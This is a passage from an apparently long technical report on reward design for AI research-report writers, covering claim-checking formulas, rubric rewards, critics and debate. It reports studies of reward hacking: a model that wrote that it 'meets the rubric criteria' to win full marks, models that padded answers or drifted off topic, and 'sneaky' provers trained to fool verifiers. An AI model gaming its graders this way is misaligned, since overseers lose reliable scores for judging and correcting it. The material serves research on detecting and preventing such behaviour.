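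These answers were far shorter than a research report. *DualStake* (2026) notes that confidence in deep research systems has received relatively little attention, and *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) considers the usual calibration methods largely infeasible for open-ended reports because they have no definitive reference answers. Spot checks would supply some of those answers, and the Brier score can be calculated on the checked claims alone. This approach is untested for training on forty-page reports.

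### Training for checkable writing

Prover-verifier games train a model to write text that a weaker checker can judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested them on school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated, so tricks that had fooled it became less likely to work.

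People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, when the prover had trained only to get right answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. The helpful prover solved more problems after the game than before training, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as its earlier ones.

It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In a test with small models, 57.0% of the solver's answers were correct, as were 56.9% of the rewritten solutions, compared with only 22.3% for an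 ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A research system could likewise do its research first and then write a checkable report. But both methods train on problems with known answers, and research questions rarely have them.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real research reports. It measures auditability, meaning how well a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's reasoning. Its rubric has eight parts, including whether the main claims have enough relevant evidence, whether the report explains how that evidence leads to the conclusion, and whether it states the conclusion's limits. One report, on the market for laboratory devices that break open cells, failed on the second of these because it attributed rising demand to the growth of the biomedical industry without explaining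 why that growth would make laboratories buy more of the devices.

Three trained annotators compared each pair of reports. Any two of them agreed 70% of the time without a rubric and 82% of the time with a rubric written for those particular reports. On pairs from deep research questions, the best existing AI judge matched the annotators' verdict 73.5% of the time. A judge trained for this purpose matched it 74.5% of the time, a difference of one pair out of 102.

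*ReportLogic* does not assess factual accuracy, so a report with a clear argument based on false figures could score well, though the clear argument would make it easier to check.

### When the evidence is decoration

Graders already tend to like citations, and a page full of quotations and confidence figures may impress them even more. The highlights in *HoT* saved time but also made people more inclined to believe the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges by labelling statements already in a report as "evidence" without adding anything. This swayed some of the judges, though padding the report worked more consistently.

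Different kinds of decoration need different checks:

| Problem | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered quotation | A program searches the source for the exact words |
| Real quotation that doesn't support the claim | A verifier compares the two |
| Quotation out of context | The checker opens the source and reads around the passage |
| Unreliable source | The checker looks for independent sources |
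| Selective choice of sources | Someone other than the writer searches for contrary evidence, including in documents that the system retrieved but didn't cite |
| The report's own claims relabelled as evidence | The checker traces each piece of evidence to a source outside the report |

The first two checks are easy to automate, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) combines them to test AI answers to clinical questions. But neither check covers anything beyond the passage the writer selected. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation: it received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not distinguish a fair quotation from a misleading one. Training a system this way would teach it to find convincing sentences.

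The 12-minute check in the Harland example includes reading around the passage but not searching for contrary trials, which could easily take an hour. A grader with four hours might therefore spend two hours on ten of these checks and two hours looking for evidence against the two most important claims. Menick and colleagues suggest giving that search to an opposing model, which would be rewarded for finding quotations that undermine the writer's.

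## Turning checks into a training reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each report, so developers have to choose a formula that turns the verdicts on its claims into a score. Different formulas can produce models that write very differently, even when the verdicts are the same.

### The share or the number of true claims

Suppose two reports answer the same question. Report A makes 60 claims, of which 57 are true, and report B makes 400, of which 320 are true. Report A scores higher if the reward is the share of claims that are true (95% against 80%), but report B scores higher if the reward is the number of true claims (320 against 57).

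Under the first reward, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the report's average claim, so the writer gains by dropping uncertain claims and keeping a short list of safe ones. Under the second, any claim that might be true helps and false claims carry no penalty, so the writer gains by padding the report.

F1@K is a compromise between the two. Wei and others, who built SAFE, introduced it with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the recall depends on how long people would like an answer to be. If a report makes $N$ claims, $T$ of them true, and $K$ is the number of true claims wanted, then

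$$P = \frac{T}{N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{T}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 57 of 60 | 320 of 400 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.89 | 1 |
| F1@64 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Recall at K = 178 | 0.32 | 1 |
| F1@178 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

A wins at K = 64 and loses badly at K = 178, although neither report has changed. Real models' scores are also sensitive to K. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5 because its answers contained too few facts.

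The formula can also reward guessing. While a report has fewer than $K$ true claims, F1@K simplifies to $2T/(N+K)$, and a new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For report A at K = 178, any guess with a better than 24% chance of being true would raise the expected score. Adding 100 guesses that are each 30% likely to be true would raise it from 0.48 to 0.51, even though about 70 of them would be false.

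Once a report has $K$ true claims, the score depends only on precision, so padding can raise it again. Adding 100 statements that nobody would dispute lifts report B from 0.89 to 0.91. VeriScore uses the same kind of formula, with $K$ set to the median number of claims in the answers to a set of questions. Such a formula stops a writer from scoring well with five safe sentences, but somebody still has to decide how many claims a question deserves. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider a fixed $K$ arbitrary, so in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* they report the number of supported claims instead.

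### What happened when claim accuracy was the reward

The same paper describes the most informative experiment on rewards of this kind. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to answer factual questions from memory. They sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training. Their reward was

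$$\text{reward} = \frac{T}{N+1} + \lambda \log(1+T) + \mu J$$

The first term is roughly the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported. The second rewards detail, with each extra claim worth less than the one before. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Setting $\lambda$ or $\mu$ to zero removes a term, so the team could test the effect of each. The last column of the table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's.

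| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
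| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the team rewarded only the share of claims that were supported, the total number of claims fell slightly, from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. The model could have raised that share by giving short answers with only safe claims. Answers did shrink in an earlier stage, when the team trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten answers to each question. That raised the supported share to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5.

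The model found a different shortcut and strayed from the question. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well made this worse, because general facts are plentiful and unlikely to be wrong. Only the preference term kept the answers relevant, and it grades each answer as a whole, the kind of grading that claim checking was supposed to replace.

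Claim-level rewards can work, at least for answers of about 40 claims. But nobody checked the results by hand. The team also used versions of VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

### Putting a price on falsehood, length and ignorance

Another approach is to score each claim separately and add up the points. Suppose a true claim adds one point and a false one subtracts $c$ points. A writer who thinks a claim has probability $p$ of being true should include it if $p - c(1-p)$ is positive. The next table shows how the lowest $p$ that justifies including a claim changes under three additional rules, with $c = 4$.

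| Rule | Include a claim if $p$ is above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claims cost $c$ points | $c/(1+c)$ | 80% |
| Every claim also costs $l$ points for length | $(c+l)/(1+c)$ | 84% if $l$ = 0.2 |
| Admitting ignorance instead earns $a$ points | $(c+a)/(1+c)$ | 84% if $a$ = 0.2 |
| A false central claim reduces the report's score to zero | $V/(V+g)$ | 91% if the rest of the report is worth $V$ = 50 and the claim $g$ = 5 |

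Report B scores higher than report A if the penalty for each false claim is less than about 3.4 points, and A scores higher if the penalty is more than that. The penalty has to be larger when the grader checks only some of the claims, for the reason given in the section on choosing claims.

A length penalty is a poor defence against padding. If a true claim earns one point and the penalty is 0.2 points per claim, a statement that nobody would dispute still adds 0.8. A penalty above one point would stop the padding, but then every true claim would lower the score. A length penalty helps only if important claims earn more than trivial ones, or if the penalty starts above some target length. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts, uses a target. A separate reward model judges whether each text is too short or too wordy for its task, and the training signal averages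 that score with scores for writing quality and format, all on a common scale so that length can't dominate. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a general quality reward to keep its answers readable as well as factual.

Credit for admitting ignorance gives the writer a reason not to guess or stay silent when a claim is doubtful. "The trial did not report deaths by age group" is more helpful to a reader than either. But a writer could keep listing unknowns to collect 0.2 points for each, so the credit should apply only to items on a list that someone else drew up. The writer could also claim not to know something to avoid a difficult search. In training, the grader has several reports on the same question, so if two of them give a figure with its source, a third shouldn't get credit for saying the figure is unknown.

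The harshest rule is automatic failure for any error. *Only Say What You Know* describes a version called binary retrieval-augmented reward, in which a verifier compares an answer with retrieved documents and the answer gets no reward if the verifier finds any contradiction. That may suit a paragraph, but a long report has many more chances to fail. If each of a report's 400 claims had a 97% chance of being true, about one report in 200,000 would contain no errors. A training algorithm can't learn from a group of reports that all score zero.

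Limiting the rule to central claims makes it workable. A report with ten central claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 60% chance of getting them all right. The verifier's mistakes then become the main problem. At the rates used earlier, it rejects 77% of false claims and 12% of true ones, so a report whose ten central claims are all true passes only 28% of the time, and one with a single false central claim passes 7% of the time. If a claim fails only after two independent checks reject it, these pass rates rise to 86% and 36%. More reports with a false central claim pass, but the gap between the two rates more than doubles.

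### Noise from sampled checks

All these formulas assume that someone has checked every claim. If the grader instead checks 20 claims picked at random, the share found to be true is still right on average, because every claim had the same chance of being picked, but it can be well off for a single report. If 30 of a report's 400 claims are false, 92.5% are true, and the estimate typically misses that figure by 5.7 percentage points.

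Training uses comparisons between reports, which are even noisier. Suppose two reports make 400 claims each, with 20 false claims in one and 30 in the other. If we check 20 claims in each, the better report scores higher 49% of the time, the worse one scores higher 24% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

The algorithm described in the first section, which compares several reports on one question, is usually some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose four reports each contain 30 false claims, and the grader happens to find zero, one, one and two errors in them. With five points deducted per error found, the reports score 100, 95, 95 and 90, and subtracting the average leaves +5, 0, 0 and −5. Training then makes the first report's text more probable, including its false claims, only because the grader happened to miss them all.

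Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns these numbers into +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A group that scored 100, 75, 75 and 50 would produce the same four values. The division therefore gives a difference due to luck as much influence as a large, real one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a version without this division.

A model can still learn accuracy from a noisy reward, because luck tends to cancel out over thousands of questions while real differences add up. But it needs many more reports. If the true accuracy of reports on the same question typically varies by two percentage points, then with 20 checks per report, only about 11% of the variance in scores comes from real differences in accuracy. With 80 checks per report, the figure is about 37%.

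Extra checks reduce noise, and combining expert checks with a cheap verifier, as in the section on choosing claims, yields more information from each expert check. Another method is to grade the answers being compared on the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on a random part of a rubric at each training step. It uses the same part for all 16 answers to a question, because an answer that happened to face easier criteria would otherwise look better than the rest.

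Reports on the same question don't share a list of claims the way answers share a rubric, but they cover many of the same topics. The grader could pick topics at random, such as the effect on deaths, and check each report's claims about them. If the reports tend to have errors on the same topics, their scores will be positively correlated and the differences between them will be less noisy. A correlation of 0.5 between two equally noisy scores halves the variance of their difference, about the same improvement as doubling the number of checks. Checking by topic would also reveal when a report leaves one out.

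### Rubric rewards in two research systems

Two openly documented research systems use a rubric score as the main part of their reward. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search, read and write cited answers. Before training, a language model searched the web on each question and wrote criteria from what it found. During training, a rubric writer also compared the model's latest answers and added criteria that separated good answers from bad ones. The system then discarded any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those that spread the scores most.

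Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, collect the evidence before writing the research question. A language model splits a topic into smaller and smaller questions and attaches documents to each, forming a tree with about 55 nodes on average. It then writes the research question and the rubric together from the nodes at the ends of the branches. The rubrics average seven criteria, 58% of them factual, and each factual criterion comes with its supporting documents.

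| Reward term | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Weighted share of criteria met. The judge sees no sources. | Weighted average, worth 50% of the reward. The judge sees the evidence for factual criteria. |
| Citations | 60% for claims whose sources support them, 40% for citations that match retrieved text | Worth 20%. Same division, but the second part also depends on the number and spread of citations. |
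| Searching | Full marks at three searches | Worth 10%. Full marks at six tool calls. |
| Format | Answer, citations and searches correctly marked | Worth 20%. Similar. |

Under DeepRubric's weights, a false claim barely lowers the reward unless it concerns one of the few facts in the rubric. In a report with 400 claims, one claim that its source doesn't support lowers the reward by 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 400, or 0.0003. Failing one of seven equally weighted criteria lowers it by 0.07, as much as about 240 unsupported claims. A false claim that matches its source doesn't lower the reward at all unless it makes the report fail a criterion.

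Both systems improved a great deal on benchmarks. DR Tulu's average over four of them rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's deep research system. DeepRubric's average over three rose from 60.8 to 68.3. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 68.2 for an intermediate version of DR Tulu, which had used about 13 times as many hours of computing. DR Tulu's final version averages 69.8 on the same three benchmarks, so DeepRubric's advantage is that it needs much less computing, not that it scores higher.

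These benchmarks mostly use rubrics too, and the RACE score in one of them, DeepResearch Bench, doesn't include accuracy as a dimension. The citation results are more relevant. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised DeepRubric's citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. It isn't clear that the citation reward causes gains like these, because when Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without that reward, performance was about the same.

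Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their rubrics respond to false claims. They took reports on 750 questions, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, and scored both versions. The original scored higher 93.9% of the time with the rubrics built from evidence trees, and 86.8% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote after searching on the question. This is encouraging, because planted errors barely changed a grader's scores in the earlier tests. But three to five errors are easier to notice than one, and the score's usefulness for training also depends on how far it falls.

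### Judge errors and rubric gaps

A rubric score can rise undeservedly because of an error by the judge or a gap in the rubric. Suppose a criterion requires a report to state the effect of monitors on admissions among patients over 70. If the report gives only the effect for all ages and the judge accepts it, the judge has made an error. If the report meets the criterion but also invents a result about deaths, the judge is right to mark the criterion as met, and the fault is in the rubric, which has no criterion that mentions deaths.

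In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement came from the judge.

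At regular points in training, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The mistakes were of much the same kinds for both judges:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge was satisfied with some of them.
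- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied.
- In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the exact point.

These mistakes affected performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

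But a good judge was not enough. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The panel's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
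|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As answers met more of the criteria for containing something, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no such link. A reward for the number of true claims would produce the same behaviour.

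The rubric-free verdicts need some caution because the instructions told the judges to rate a long list with several mistakes below a brief answer with none, which somewhat disadvantaged the trained model. The finding also comes from short answers written without search. Still, the explanation is supported by the comparison on HealthBench, where criteria for avoiding something carry 22.5% of the rubric weight. In 33% of cases there, the rubric-based judges favoured the trained model while the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained one, compared with 70% on the original rubrics (both figures exclude ties).

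### Answers that vouch for themselves

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) found a cruder form of reward hacking when comparing two ways to prepare a small model for rubric-based training on science questions. In the usual method, the model first imitates answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this model's answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

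One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model wrote in its answer that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer full marks. When the team regraded the flagged answers and told the same judge not to credit such statements, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

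The second method is on-policy distillation. The small model writes its own answers without seeing the rubric, and the larger model, which can see it, supplies probabilities for each next word. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the answers, and the stricter grading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. For their final results, Wang, Shi and colleagues used a different judge that had to quote the text that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. Self-praise alone isn't enough to pass this test, but a false statement can still pass because the judge quotes the answer rather than a source.

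In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to the reward. Training without the bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. They also tried several other biases, and in the six runs where the model exploited one, it generally did so sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers. If that pattern holds for research reports, length and citations would be among the first features a model exploits.

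### How much the remedies help

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward every time. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that they did not use in training.

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Late in medical training, the panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria instead of about 65% |
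| Rubrics built from evidence (Zhu and colleagues) | Missed 46 of 750 altered reports instead of 99 |
| Evolving rubrics (Shao and colleagues) | Up to two points on the benchmark average |
| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Late in training, up to seven points on science questions and three on medical ones |
| On-policy distillation first (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | 1.7% of answers flagged for vouching for themselves instead of 75.2% |

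Evolving rubrics can catch tricks nobody foresaw. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues asked a model for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. The rubric writer added a criterion against the code, which then became rarer. But the rubric writer can add criteria only for faults it detects, and a false claim with a plausible citation is hard to detect.

Rubric dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have given a much higher score than running dropout to step 600. The training reward can't be used to find that peak, because it keeps rising after the peak has passed.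 Yang and colleagues instead had their stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, grade answers to a fixed set of questions every 20 steps. A developer training a report writer could do the same with a few dozen carefully checked reports, and stop training when their accuracy starts to fall.

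## Critics and debate

Every reward in the previous section depends on someone noticing a report's errors. A developer can give that job to a second model, the critic, which picks the claim it rates most likely to be false and gives evidence against it. The grader then checks only that claim.

### One critic and one claim

Suppose again that 12 of a report's 400 claims are false. A random sample of 20 claims then has a 46% chance of including at least one false claim. If the first claim the critic picks is false half the time, checking that claim alone has a 50% chance of finding an error, slightly better than checking the random 20.

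A good critic also makes the verifier's rejections more trustworthy. The verifier in the earlier examples rejects 77% of false claims and 12% of true ones. If it checked a random sample from this report, only about 17% of the claims it rejected would be false, because true claims are much more common. If it checked the claims chosen by the critic, about 87% of those it rejected would be false. In practice this figure would probably be lower, since a true claim that looks wrong to the critic may look wrong to the verifier too.

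Critics and random samples deter different kinds of error. With random checks of 5% of claims and 80% detection, the penalty for a false claim had to exceed 25 times the gain from making it. If a report contains one false claim and the critic names it 70% of the time, a penalty of twice the gain is enough. But a critic that names one claim per report does little to deter a writer who makes 30 false claims, because at least 29 of them will go unnamed. A developer would also still want a random sample to estimate the error rate, since a report with one error and a report with 30 can both fail the critic's check.

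What if the critic invents faults? A critic that must always name a claim will name a true one whenever the report is accurate, so it needs the option of staying silent and a reason to use it. Suppose it earns one point when the grader upholds its objection and loses $c$ points when the grader rejects it. If the objection has probability $p$ of being upheld, raising it pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

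which is 50% for $c = 1$ and 80% for $c = 4$. A low penalty fills the grader's day with false alarms, while a high one keeps the critic quiet about real errors it is only fairly sure of. If the grader accepts objections without checking them, the critic learns that inventing faults pays, and the writer learns to leave out true claims that are easy to attack.

When a critic flags no errors, the report may have none or the critic may have missed some. A developer can plant in some reports claims whose accuracy is already known, and count how often the critic flags one.

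### Early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested an early critic model at OpenAI. People looked for faults in short summaries of some aspect of a passage, either alone or with eight criticisms from it. When a summary contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, people found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms.

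The extra objections were about as good as the unaided ones. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when the critics had help and 73% when they didn't, while the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. Most of the model's criticisms were about what the summary had left out. That is promising for catching omissions, but the model was given the whole passage, whereas a trial missing from a research report could be anywhere in the literature.

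McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a model called CriticGPT on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the results. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

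The critic also invented more bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating 28 candidate reviews and picking the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the review and $h$ is the number of passages it criticises. A higher $\lambda$ produces reviews that catch more real bugs and contain more imaginary ones. They didn't know which setting would be best for training. When contractors edited the critic's reviews, the results were about as comprehensive as the critic's own and had fewer invented problems.

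In a final test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critic, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so the comparison mostly measures how well it selects answers to recheck. Some reviewers may also have accepted a bad criticism. About three-quarters of the objections did not lead to a much lower rating, which would mean many wasted checks in a report with hundreds of claims.

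### Debating one conclusion

If the writer can't answer a critic, a convincing but false objection can discredit a true claim. Debate lets the writer respond. Two models argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both models see a question, state their answers, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither model has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

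Take the invented report on home monitoring, which recommends a monitor for everyone with heart failure because admissions in the Harland trial fell by 18%. A debate about that recommendation might go as follows:

1. The opponent picks the weakest point it can find. It argues that the 18% fall applied only to patients over 70.
2. The writer can concede, which loses the debate, or defend the claim. It quotes the admission counts in Source A, which do give a fall of 18%.
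3. The opponent accepts the quotation and the arithmetic, but replies that the paragraph counts only the older patients.
4. The two sides now disagree about one thing, which is whom the paragraph on page 41 describes. The judge opens page 41, reads around the quotation, and rules for the opponent.

The judge has read about a page of a 60-page source and has not looked at the cost of the monitors, the deaths or the rest of the report. Irving and colleagues had long answers like this in mind. In one of their examples, the judge requests a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, and each side would reveal only small parts of either answer to the judge.

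### Why the judge's work stays small

In a debate, the judge's work grows with the depth of the argument rather than its size. Suppose a report's conclusion rests on seven claims, each of those on seven others, and each of those on seven more, for a total of 343 facts at the bottom. At each level, the opponent says which of the seven claims is wrong and the debate ignores the other six, so it passes through only three choices. Another level would raise the number of facts to 2,401 but the number of choices only to four.

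In a mathematical example from Irving and colleagues, one side says how many prime numbers are below some large number and how many of them fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They split that half again and continue until a single number remains. This takes 20 steps for a range of about a million numbers and 21 for two million. The judge only has to check whether the counts add up and whether the last number is prime.

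The same idea has a formal version. Let $H(q, x, y)$ be 1 if the judge, having heard question $q$, the writer's claim $x$ and the opponent's reply $y$, decides for the writer. The writer can be sure of winning a two-step debate exactly when

$$\exists x \; \forall y \quad H(q, x, y) = 1$$

The first debater can win if there is a claim that holds up for every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to that condition. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems whose full solutions would be far too long to read. They present this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no debater plays perfectly.

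Judging a whole argument by one part of it works only if the opponent chooses that part well. If the writer can defend the weakest point, the rest of the argument is probably sound, but defending a random point is much less evidence of that.

### What has to be true for honesty to win

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A writer wins when the opponent fails to persuade the judge to reject the writer's claim, so honesty is the better strategy if the opponent can discredit false claims more often than true ones. For example, if an opponent can discredit 70% of false claims and 20% of true ones, honest writers win 80% of their debates and dishonest ones 30%. If it can discredit both equally often, training the writer on the results does not reward accuracy.

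Three conditions help keep $h$ above $f$. The opponent needs roughly the writer's ability and access to the same sources. The judge has to get the last small question right, using evidence that neither side can fake. And the writer must not be able to change the claim once the debate begins. Irving and colleagues demonstrated this last point with a game in which two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was right 59% of the time when shown six random pixels. After a debate, it was right 89% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74% if the liar did not. A claim in a report, such as "admissions fell", should therefore have a definite meaning before the debate starts.

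Finding the flaw also has to be feasible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory of debate allowed the honest side computing power that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs far less, even against a dishonest side with exponential resources. A dishonest writer can still try to hide a flaw in an argument too complex for anyone to search (see the next section).

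### Experiments with a hidden story

The first tests of debate, in 2022, used one or two rounds of argument and did not make judges more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story of about 6,300 tokens, which only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 people who debated and judged came from New York University's debate team.

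Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They chose it as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where no one argues the other side.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, but AI models did all the arguing, over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Both people and AI models judged the debates.

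| Who judged whom | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the first study, debate didn't help when GPT-4 argued. It quoted less than people did and often repeated itself. As an adviser, it was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need for an opponent. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Human debates were shorter than consultancies (an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4) and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

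Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones a judge would like best. This made judges more accurate in debates, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew, but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. The result is the best experimental support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also suggests that a developer who doesn't know the right answers could still train models to be persuasive, as long as someone argues the other side.

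The remaining mistakes look partly fixable. In 46% of the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### From one story to the open literature

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael used a long AI-written report on public policy as an example of work that is hard to give useful feedback on. Such a report differs from a story in ways that mostly make debate harder.

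A story is the final authority on its own plot, so a genuine quotation from it is close to proof, but a quotation from a published study settles much less, because another study may contradict it and the judge then has to decide which is better. The debaters in these experiments could also read their entire source, whereas nobody has read all the published research, and no quotation can establish that a relevant trial doesn't exist. Khan and colleagues say that their results depend on verified quotations, without which the dishonest side could make up a different plot. They leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is published research.

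Judges also come to a made-up story with no opinion, whereas people who grade a report on drug policy often start with one. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five points of 50–50.

A person grading a report can open the sources, so a fair test of critics or debate compares them with a grader who has the same amount of time and searches alone. That grader is harder to beat than a judge who cannot see the sources.

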